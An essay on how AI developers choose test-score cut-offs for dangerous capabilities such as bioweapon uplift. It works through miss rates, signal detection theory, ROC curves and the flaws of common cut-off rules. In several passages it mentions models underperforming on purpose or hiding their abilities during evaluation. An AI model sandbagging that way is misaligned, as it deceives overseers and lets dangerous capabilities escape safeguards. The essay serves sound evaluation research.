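# Miss Rates and Threshold Choice in Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities

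## What a capability forecast, a threshold and a miss are

A capability forecast is a judgement, drawn from test scores, that an AI model has a dangerous capability or will have it by a stated time. Dangerous capabilities are those that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers make these forecasts about their most advanced models during training and before release, and use them to decide what to do with each model next. Most of this is voluntary, although the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

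Assessing a model that already exists is still a forecast, because the tester has to judge from its performance under test conditions what other people will later manage to do with it. The tester raises a false alarm by flagging a harmless model as dangerous, and makes a miss by passing a dangerous model as safe.

### Why a score stands in for the danger

The direct test of whether a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon would be to give an amateur the model and see whether they build one, but nobody may run that test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses this case to explain what developers do instead. They check whether the model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. The reasoning is that making the weapon takes certain knowledge, which the test measures,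 so a model that scores badly cannot be much help.

Each step of that reasoning can fail. A model might score well and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. More worryingly, it might score badly and still help in a way the test didn't measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but contributes to a weapon by another route.

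Human uplift trials measure a model's danger more directly. They compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, and the difference is the model's contribution. But these trials are slow and expensive, and according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the reports of red teams (experts who try to draw harmful output from a model) rarely include such a comparison. This omission matters because a model's danger depends on how much it adds to what people could already do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a harmful capability.

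Developers still have to act on the scores. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier AI safety framework, a document in which a company describes how it will manage risks as its models grow more capable. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google runs "early warning evaluations" on a model. If Google finds that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels, it treats the risk as acceptable and may release the model, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. If the results instead reach a warning level, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous capability and draws up a response. That usually means tighter security and safeguards on use, though Google may also revise the warning level if the model still looks far from that capability.

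OpenAI similarly first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported that after further evaluations it believed the model did meet that level, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also taken more drastic measures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pauses in internal training, and the holding back of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. A miss prevents these responses, because a developer has no reason to add safeguards against a capability it believes the model lacks.

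### Three things called a threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion about misses starts there.

A capability threshold is the level of real-world ability at which a model counts as dangerous. Shah and colleagues place it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Whether a model has passed that threshold does not depend on whether a test for it exists.

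A cut-off is the test score at or above which the tester flags the model as dangerous. In the pathogen example, the capability threshold might be "substantial help to an amateur making a weapon" and the cut-off 70% of the questions right. Whoever chose 70% hoped it would match the threshold, but it may not. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) allows the capability threshold itself to be a test score. This is convenient and makes disputes easier to settle, but it hides the possibility that the score is set too high or too low.

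An alert threshold is a cut-off set below the score expected at the capability threshold, so that the flag comes before the danger. A developer who expects 70% at the capability threshold might set the alert at 55%. The gap is the safety buffer, and it has to cover both growth between tests and error in the measurement. Shah and colleagues report that developers set such buffers in months or in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. (Google's own alert thresholds may also draw on expert assessments, so they need not be a single number.)

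Regulation also uses compute thresholds and risk thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish both from capability thresholds. Compute thresholds apply to the number of calculations used to train a model, while risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to define risk thresholds too, but to use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on alone.

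Often there is no cut-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for how well it quantified its thresholds. The framework described the danger in words (enabling someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon) and named the tests, but it gave no score that would trigger safeguards, so nobody can work out a miss rate for it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) later proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is useful because it is a number, but it is only distantly related to weapon-making. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems might be dangerous in a particular area while scoring poorly on tests of general capability, so the other evaluations would have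 to catch those systems.

Even the capability threshold is a chosen point on a continuous scale of danger. One model might save an amateur an afternoon in the library and another a year of failed experiments, with no natural break between them. Shah and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" the ability to cause harm needs a precise quantity before anyone can test for it. Google now tracks some lower levels, at which it sees significant but not yet severe risk. Anthropic admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the third version of its safety framework, that levels fixed in advance turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody was sure they had passed it, so Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. Any count of "dangerous models" therefore depends on where the threshold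 is set, and lowering it can raise the count even if no model has changed.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the threshold is fixed and a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 190.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Four rates come out of this table:

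- The miss rate, also known as the false-negative rate, is the share of truly dangerous models that the test fails to flag: 2 of 10, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of models without the dangerous capability that the test flags: 19 of 190, or 10%.
- The base rate is the share of tested models that truly have the capability: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- The false omission rate is the share of cleared models that are in fact dangerous: 2 of 173, or about 1.2%.

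The regulator could therefore announce that about 98.8% of the cleared models are safe, and a critic could reply that the test missed one dangerous model in five. Both would be right, because the two missed models are among 173 cleared models but only 10 dangerous ones.

The false omission rate is the probability that a model that passed the test is dangerous, which is the relevant figure for someone about to use a cleared model with no other information about it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the test as a barrier needs the miss rate, the probability that a dangerous model will pass.

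It is easy to be too impressed by the 98.8%. A regulator who threw the test away and cleared all 200 models could say that 95% of cleared models were safe, with a miss rate of 100%. Most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate. And the base rate can change. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous and the test were exactly as good as before, it would clear 20 dangerous models and 90 others, and the false omission rate would be 18%. In general, for a miss rate *m*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*,

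false omission rate = *mb* / [*mb* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)].

As models improve, more of them will exceed any fixed capability threshold, so last year's reassuring percentage may not hold this year even if the test has not got worse.

A miss rate can also mislead if it is reported without a false-alarm rate, because a test that flags everything never misses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a version of this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records, 52.7% of them labelled unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of flags that are correct. At the 5% base rate in the table, the same strategy would score less than 0.1.

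Misses and false alarms also have to be weighed against each other. Gekker and colleagues observe that an overly strict evaluation does damage too, since it restricts useful models needlessly and can make people lose trust in the evaluation before a real danger appears. In discussing whether to test a model further, the Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. The loss ratio expresses such judgements as a number, the harm from one miss divided by the harm from one false alarm. With a loss ratio of 100, the 2 misses in the table do as much harm as 200 false alarms, more than ten times the harm from the 19 that the test raised.

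### Four ways to miss

The 20% in the table doesn't show why the two dangerous models got through. This can happen in four main ways, which need different remedies.

First, the cut-off may be too high, so a dangerous model can score below it even when the test measures the model correctly. The Frontier Model Forum counts choosing a concerning score among the hardest parts of an assessment. It describes one common approach, which is to treat the risk as low while a novice using the model performs well below an expert. This assumes that danger begins only near expert level. If a novice could do serious harm at a lower level, models that raise novices to that level but not close to expert level would pass. The number of dangerous models that pass also depends on the separation, which is the distance between the mean scores of dangerous and other models, in standard deviations. When the separation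 is small, the two groups' scores overlap heavily and any cut-off misclassifies some models.

Second, the test may be too small. If a model produces a certain harmful output once in a thousand attempts, a hundred independent attempts will find nothing about 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, for rare harms, a clean result is almost as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, and so is hardly evidence either way. A test can also cover too narrow a range of ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of testing, includes a case in which evaluators lack the resources to build tests for higher levels of ability. As an AI system's ability rises past the highest level they can test, their estimate falls further and further below its true level.

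Third, elicitation may be too weak. Elicitation is the effort (prompting, tools, fine-tuning, repeated attempts) that testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues cite work that raised scores on a test of hacking skill by up to 20 times, using techniques that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. A model may also score low because its safety training makes it refuse the questions, or because it underperforms on purpose. Lowering the cut-off helps little in these cases, since a model that refuses every question can score zero. One check is a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the test does not flag that model, a low score from a new one means very little. Even if the test does flag it, the new model's low score may be misleading, because the new model may need different prompting or may be hiding its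 ability when the reference model was not.

Finally, a model may gain the capability between tests. Even if the last score was accurate, the developer may since have trained the model further, or outsiders may have found better ways to use it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better prompting or tools may bring abilities within reach months after launch. Google fully assesses a model before its first external release, but repeats the assessment for a later version only if it judges that the model has gained materially in capability and that the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The safety buffer has to cover any gains between assessments, and Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer to cover.

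## How a cut-off on a test score becomes a miss rate

If testers know how models with a dangerous capability score and how models without it score, they can calculate the miss rate at any cut-off. The usual method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers developed in the early 1950s to describe how well a receiver can tell a faint signal from noise.

### Two overlapping curves

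Suppose a tester gives the same test to many models and already knows which ones are dangerous. The harmless models get 40% of the questions right on average, and the dangerous ones get 60%. Scores vary within each group because models differ in skill, in how well the questions happen to suit them, and in luck. In both groups the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of each group score within 10 points of its average.

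Subtracting 40 from each score and dividing by 10 makes the scores easier to work with. The harmless models then have a mean of 0, the dangerous ones a mean of 2, and both groups a standard deviation of 1, so the separation, *d*, is 2. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that this rescaling changes none of the error rates, so the same calculation works for a test marked out of 50 or out of 5,000.

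When both curves are drawn on one axis, the harmless curve peaks at 0 and the dangerous curve at *d*, and they cross halfway between. The cut-off, *c*, is a vertical line, and the tester flags every model on or to the right of it. The area under the dangerous curve to the left of the line is the miss rate, and the area under the harmless curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line to the left lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

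The function Φ (the Greek letter phi) turns those areas into numbers. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *z*. Half of the curve lies below its mean, so Φ(0) = 50%. About 16% lies more than one standard deviation below the mean, so Φ(−1) ≈ 16%, and about 2% lies more than two below, so Φ(−2) ≈ 2%. Spreadsheets and statistics programs have Φ built in.

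A dangerous model slips through if it scores below *c*. The dangerous group's mean is *d*, so this happens when a model falls at least *d* − *c* short of its own group's average. For a harmless model to raise a false alarm, it has to score *c* or more. Therefore:

miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d*)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

With *d* = 2 and the cut-off halfway between the means, at *c* = 1, the miss rate is Φ(−1) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1), both 15.9%. This cut-off misses nearly one dangerous model in six, although it looks like the natural choice because it treats the two groups alike.

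### What a lower miss rate costs

A tester can choose the miss rate first and calculate the cut-off from it. For a 1% miss rate, the cut-off must be 2.33 standard deviations below the mean score of dangerous models, because 1% of a bell curve lies below that point. For 5% the distance is 1.64 standard deviations, and for 10% it is 1.28. The second formula then gives the false-alarm rate.

| Miss rate | Cut-off (*d* = 2) | False-alarm rate (*d* = 2) | Cut-off (*d* = 3) | False-alarm rate (*d* = 3) |
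|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15.9% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 23.6% | 1.72 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 36.1% | 1.36 | 8.8% |
| 1% | −0.33 | 62.8% | 0.67 | 25.0% |

At *d* = 2, the cut-off for a 1% miss rate is below zero, the average score of harmless models. In the original marks, the cut-off is about 37%, and harmless models average 40%. A regulator who used it on 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, would flag about 119 of the 190 harmless ones.

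Each further point of misses removed also adds more false alarms. Lowering the miss rate from 15.9% to 10% adds about 1.3 percentage points of false alarms for each point of misses removed. That figure rises to 2.5 points between 10% and 5%, and to nearly 7 between 5% and 1%. At a miss rate of 1%, the next small reduction adds false alarms at a rate of about 14 to 1. The ratio rises because the cut-off moves into the thin tail of the dangerous curve, where there are few misses left to remove, and into the thick part of the harmless curve. Which row to choose depends on the loss ratio, but no cut-off gives the bottom row's miss rate with the top row's false-alarm rate.

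A test that separates the groups more widely gives fewer false alarms at the same miss rate. The right-hand columns show a test with a separation of three standard deviations. At a 1% miss rate, its false-alarm rate is 25%, so it would still flag about 48 of the regulator's 190 harmless models. Reducing false alarms to 10% while keeping misses at 1% would require a separation of about 3.6 standard deviations, and reducing them to 1% would require about 4.7.

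Landy also gives a formula for calculating the separation from a pair of observed error rates, which adds the distance from the harmless mean to the cut-off and the distance from the cut-off to the dangerous mean. A test with 10% false alarms has its cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If it also misses 20% of dangerous models, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below the dangerous mean. The separation is then about 2.1, so this is roughly the *d* = 2 test in the table, used with a fairly high cut-off.

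Two testers can report very different miss rates because one has a better test, or because their tests are equally good and one tester flags models more readily. The miss rate alone can't distinguish these cases. The method's main attraction is that it can, by using the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together, provided the assumptions about the curves hold.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a test performs at every possible cut-off. Each point represents one cut-off, usually with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, or 100% minus the miss rate.

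Every ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is so high that the test flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A useless test, which gives dangerous and harmless models the same distribution of scores, produces a straight diagonal between those corners. The curve for a better test bends towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and there are no false alarms. For *d* = 2, the curve passes through a hit rate of 84% at 16% false alarms, 90% at 24% and 95% at 36%. It then flattens, reaching 99% only at 63% false alarms.

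The odd name comes from radio engineering. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a varying voltage for a fixed time and has to decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Their solution was to work out how probable the voltage would be with a signal present, divide by how probable it would be with noise alone, and answer "signal" when this ratio exceeds a chosen level. Each level has its own chance of a false alarm and its own chance of detection, and the ROC curve plots these against each other. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio always rises with the score, so a single cut-off on the score does the same job. (At the 1% row for *d* = 2 the ratio is about 1 to 14. The tester is flagging models whose scores are 14 times more typical of a harmless model than of a dangerous one.)

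The first curves called ROC curves appeared in 1953. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), which reviews the early papers, reports no evidence for the common claim that radar operators used them in the Second World War. British operators judged the blips on the screen by eye. Also in 1953, Philip Woodward published a version with the miss rate on one axis instead of the hit rate. He wrote that the right balance might depend on prior probabilities and on "the kind of disaster which would result from mistakes", which is close to the problem an AI developer faces.

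Psychologists quickly took up the idea. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied it to people trying to see a light against a uniformly lit background. Medical researchers later applied it to diagnostic tests, with patients in place of signals. *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* makes the point that matters most for capability tests, which is that the share of sick people a test catches and the share of healthy people it clears both depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. The ROC curve shows every pair of these figures that the test could produce as the threshold varies.

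### Why the area under the curve can mislead

A whole curve is awkward to report, so people often report the area under it. The area is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For two bell curves with equal spread, the area is Φ(*d*/√2), or about 0.92 for *d* = 2 and 0.98 for *d* = 3.

Although this test has a high area under the ROC curve (0.92), it can get its miss rate down to 1% only by flagging 63% of harmless models.

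Both are correct, because the area measures something different. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. So a regulator given one dangerous model and one harmless model could pick the higher scorer as the dangerous one and be right 92% of the time. In practice, though, regulators get a single model and have to decide whether to clear it.

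The area under an ROC curve also depends very little on the part of the curve that matters when a miss would do serious harm. Hit rates above 99%, where misses are below 1%, occupy only the top hundredth of the graph's height, so that band can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. For the *d* = 2 test it contributes less than 0.004. Two tests could therefore have almost the same area even though only one of them is usable at a 1% miss rate.

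Hanley and McNeil's example shows the same thing in real data. A radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the area under the resulting curve was 0.893. If a hospital had followed up every scan not rated "definitely normal", it would have followed up 25 of the 58 normal scans, a false-alarm rate of 43%. It would still have missed 3 of the 51 abnormal scans, or about 6%, and with those ratings it could have missed fewer only by following up every scan.

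Other summary figures have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tests how well AI models judge records of AI behaviour and reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records a model recognises and the share of safe records it clears. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.1 both score 0.76, but o3-mini clears 97% of the safe records and GPT-4.1 only 61%. o3-mini must therefore miss about 45% of the unsafe records, and GPT-4.1 about 9%. Their equal scores are no help in choosing which one to use to catch unsafe behaviour.

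When the stakes are high, a more useful summary is the false-alarm rate at a stated miss rate, such as "25% false alarms at 1% misses". This describes only one point on the curve, but it can be the point the tester plans to use.

### If the curves are not so tidy

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that both curves are normal and have the same spread. Hanley and McNeil report that data from psychology and medical imaging tend to fit ROC curves drawn from two normal distributions reasonably well, though the spreads are not necessarily equal. There are too few dangerous AI models to check the shape of their scores in the same way, so it matters how much the numbers would change if the assumptions were wrong.

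Throughout the following table, the harmless models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous models' scores have a mean of 2, except in the row where some of them score like harmless ones. A tester who assumed that both groups' scores had the same spread would choose the cut-off of −0.33 to get a 1% miss rate.

| Scores of dangerous models | Misses at cut-off 1 | Misses at cut-off −0.33 | False alarms needed for 1% misses | Area under ROC curve |
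|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 63% | 0.92 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 25.2% | 6.0% | 93% | 0.87 |
| 5% score like harmless models | 19.3% | 2.8% | 83% | 0.90 |
| Long lower tail, same mean and spread as the first row | 13.5% | 3.6% | 95% | 0.92 |

If the cut-off is below the dangerous models' mean score, a wider spread in their scores raises the miss rate because more scores fall below the cut-off, and a narrower spread lowers it. If the cut-off is above that mean, the effect is reversed. The spread of harmless models' scores affects false alarms but not the miss rate at a given cut-off.

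There is good evidence from other fields that the two groups' scores often aren't equally spread. When both axes of an ROC graph are in standard deviations, equal spread produces a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets reviewed experimental curves and found straight lines with various slopes. The slope is the spread of the harmless group divided by that of the dangerous group, so a tester with results at several cut-offs could use it to check whether the spreads are equal.

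I expect dangerous AI models to be the more varied group, since the label covers everything from a model that has barely crossed the capability threshold to one far beyond it.

A model that has only just crossed the capability threshold tends to score near the bottom of the group of models past it, so its chance of being missed is higher than the group's miss rate. The first model to cross may well have only just done so.

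Landy adds that when one group's scores are more spread out, very low scores as well as very high ones are more likely to come from that group, so the best rule has two cut-offs and flags both extremes. For a capability test, this would mean looking again at a suspiciously bad result, such as a score worse than random guessing.

Refusals, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance may give dangerous models' scores a long lower tail, with some models far below the rest. This raises the miss rate, proportionally most at strict (low) cut-offs. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models score just like harmless ones. At a cut-off of 1, misses rise by about a fifth, from 15.9% to 19.3%. At −0.33 they nearly triple, while the area under the curve falls only from 0.92 to 0.90. If that 5% scored zero marks instead, the miss rate would be at least 5% at any cut-off above zero marks.

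*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a more general reason to expect such a tail. In its model, a test can show that a system has reached some level of danger, but never a level it hasn't reached, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by more than *x* is e^(−*rx*), where *r* is the sensitivity. As *x* grows, this chance shrinks much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve.

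In the last row of the table, dangerous models' scores have that shape, with the mean still at 2 and the standard deviation still at 1. At a cut-off of 1, the test misses slightly fewer models than before, and the area is still 0.92. But a 1% miss rate now requires accepting 95% false alarms, which makes the test nearly useless at that cut-off. A tester who checked only the average scores, the spread and the area would see no difference between this test and the one in the first row.

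**Several abilities at once.** The two-curve picture and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* both place danger on a single scale. But making a weapon might require a model to help with planning, obtaining materials and fixing failed experiments. Suppose a developer tests these three abilities separately, each with *d* = 2 and a 5% miss rate, and flags a model only if it reaches all three cut-offs. A dangerous model is then missed if it falls short on any one test. If the errors are independent, the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the same models tend to fail all three tests, for instance because they refuse everything, the combined rate is closer to 5%.

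The developer gets fewer false alarms in return. A harmless model that lacks all three abilities would trigger the flag only about 5% of the time, although one that lacks only one would still trigger it about 33% of the time. To cut the combined miss rate to 1%, again assuming independent errors, each test would need a miss rate of about 0.33%. The false-alarm rate for models lacking one ability would then be about 76%, worse than the 63% for a single test.

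Flagging a model that reaches *any* of the three cut-offs has the opposite effect, with far fewer misses and far more false alarms. It is also the safer rule if the person using the model can supply the abilities the model lacks. An experienced laboratory worker may not need help with failed experiments, so a model with only the other two abilities could be enough for them.

A developer might also test only one of the three abilities. Every dangerous model has that ability, so the miss rate at a given cut-off stays the same. But the test will also flag most of the harmless models that have that ability and lack the others. If the developer raises the cut-off to reduce these false alarms, the miss rate goes up.

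## Why common cut-offs miss too many dangerous models

The usual ways of choosing a cut-off give miss rates that are too high for a test of dangerous capabilities. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. The scores of dangerous models overlap with those of other models, so a tester can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.
2. The tolerable miss rate is small, because a single missed model could contribute to a catastrophe.
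3. The usual rules for choosing a cut-off take no account of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

If all three are true, a cut-off chosen by one of these rules will have a tolerable miss rate only by luck.

### Do the scores have to overlap?

With a good enough test, the scores of dangerous and harmless models would barely overlap, and a regulator could safely set the cut-off halfway between the two averages. If the averages were five standard deviations apart, instead of the two in the worked example, that cut-off would miss only 0.6% of dangerous models and flag only 0.6% of harmless ones.

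This objection holds for the midpoint, but not for every cut-off. A cut-off at the average score of dangerous models misses half of them, however far apart the groups are. If 5% of models were dangerous, the cut-off that classifies the most models correctly would still miss 2.8% of the dangerous ones.

It is also hard to know whether a test is this good. Suppose a developer finds the five-point gap by comparing old, weak models with models far beyond the capability threshold. The gap is wide partly because the comparison leaves out the models in between. The next model might be only just dangerous, with an expected score of 2.5, and a cut-off at the midpoint would then miss it half the time. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to about 0.2, which would flag 43% of the old models.

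Real tests vary in how well they separate models that need stricter protections from models that don't. In its May 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections, but cleared Sonnet 4. On one set of 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat human experts on 17. Sonnet 3.7, an older model released without those protections, beat them on 18. If Anthropic's overall judgements were right, these questions failed to separate Opus 4 from the two models that did not need the stricter protections. A long virology task separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 more clearly, with scores of 83% and 55%.

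### How small is a tolerable miss rate?

A missed model causes harm only if somebody wants to use it for an attack and is able to carry the attack out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, discuss two obstacles that sceptics emphasise: the need for hands-on skill that people learn only by doing laboratory work, and the need for access to a well-equipped laboratory. They conclude that tests of AI models mostly fail to cover these obstacles, but that the obstacles don't rule out the danger. Since false alarms have drawbacks too, a critic could fairly ask why the miss rate has to be very low.

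How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and that a false alarm costs $20 million in delay and unnecessary safeguards. The expected cost of a miss is then $2 billion, or 100 times the cost of a false alarm, so the loss ratio is 100. Under the decision rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a developer with that loss ratio should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to 100. A higher loss ratio would require stronger evidence that the model is safe.

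The number of models matters too, because a miss rate applies to each one. If ten dangerous models take a test with a 16% miss rate, and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that the test misses at least one. At a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 10%.

The critic is right that this doesn't establish 1%, or any other figure, as the correct miss rate for every developer. A developer with good safeguards to limit harm when the test misses a dangerous model can tolerate more misses than one without them. But it needs to know the test's miss rate to judge whether those safeguards are enough.

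### The usual rules, applied to the example

The following table applies five standard rules to the worked example, with a separation of two standard deviations and a base rate of 5%. The last column gives the loss ratio at which each cut-off would be best.

| Rule for choosing the cut-off | Cut-off | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Loss ratio that would justify it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Midpoint between the averages | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 19 |
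| At most 5% false alarms | 1.64 | 36.1% | 5.0% | 5.2 |
| Highest F1 | 1.95 | 48% | 2.6% | 2.9 |
| Average score of dangerous models | 2.00 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.6 |
| Highest accuracy | 2.47 | 68.2% | 0.7% | 1 |

Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should reject all five.

Choosing the cut-off that maximizes accuracy, the share of all models classified correctly, works worst. The most accurate cut-off classifies 96% of models correctly, but clearing every model untested would classify 95% correctly. The midpoint classifies only 84% correctly, although it misses far fewer dangerous models. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, and there are so many more harmless models than dangerous ones that accuracy depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. With a base rate of 1%, the most accurate cut-off would rise to 3.30 and miss 90% of dangerous models.

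Many classifiers produce a probability, and users flag whatever scores above 0.5 by default, which gives the highest accuracy if the probabilities are right. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes classifiers that predict which computer-generated exam questions reviewers will reject. At a cut-off of 0.5, the version that read only the questions' text caught 56% of the bad ones. A version that also used written critiques caught 90% at a cut-off of 0.25, but wrongly flagged 58% of the good ones. The paper suggests that the lower cut-off may be preferable because a new question costs much less to produce than to evaluate. The default of 0.5 doesn't take into account which of the two errors is worse.

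Another common rule is to limit false alarms first. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of software that detects AI-generated music, allows at most 5% false alarms and then chooses the cut-off that catches the most AI-generated tracks. This makes sense if the main worry is wrongly accusing a human musician of using AI. For dangerous capabilities, the main worry is missing a dangerous model, so the limit should apply to misses. In the worked example, a 5% limit on false alarms produces a 36% miss rate.

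F1 looks more promising because it does not count the harmless models that the test correctly clears. It is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of dangerous models that the test flags) and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so a low value of either brings it down. But F1 does not account for the harm from a miss, and the cut-off that maximises it depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, that cut-off misses 48% of dangerous models. With the same test and the same potential damage from a dangerous model, a base rate of 52.7% would lower the cut-off to 0.80, which would miss about 11%.

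In the R-Judge benchmark, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time earns a good F1 score. This constant answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*), or 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, compared this with the scores of 21 real models. Five of them scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was better at recognising safe records than the other 17 models in the audit's main comparison, scored 0.702, only 0.012 above the constant answer.

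Balanced accuracy fixes that problem, since giving the same answer for every model scores only 0.5. In the worked example, however, the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy is the midpoint, which still misses 16% of dangerous models.

If a developer estimates the average score of dangerous models and flags only models that reach it, about half of dangerous models will be missed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids this mistake in its template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The template has developers publish both the score they expect at the capability threshold and a lower early-warning score, which serves as an alert threshold.

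AI developers could object to the third premise because they combine several tests with expert judgement and can overrule a single score, rather than choosing cut-offs from a list of statistical formulas. That objection is fair, so the cut-offs they actually publish need a separate look.

### A coding score as the trigger

The industry has no agreed method for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that most companies use these thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but it leaves the choice of method open.

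Magic, which develops AI for programming, chose to require a full set of dangerous-capability tests for any model that scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The highest reference score behind this threshold was 48.8%, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review published in December 2025. METR lists the same figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

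Magic's cut-off was therefore just above the best score among the models it used for comparison. Passing it would show that Magic had caught up with its strongest competitors at programming. A company that is well behind the leaders has some reason to think that its models add little danger, so the rule isn't arbitrary. But the rule doesn't show at what score a model becomes dangerous, and a model could be good at biology and mediocre at programming. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of such cases. Nobody can calculate the miss rate, because that would require LiveCodeBench scores from models known to be dangerous, and nobody has published a set of such scores.

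### Parity with human experts

Many published cut-offs are set at the performance of human experts, on the theory that a model as good as an expert could give a novice an expert's help. In the two-curve picture, this cut-off could fall anywhere. If experts score the same as the average dangerous model, the cut-off misses half of the dangerous models. For it to miss only 1%, experts would have to score 2.33 standard deviations below that average.

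Anthropic's 2025 system card uses several versions of this rule, alongside other cut-offs:

| Test | Published cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Biological weapons questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | 3 of 4 | Not on all four |
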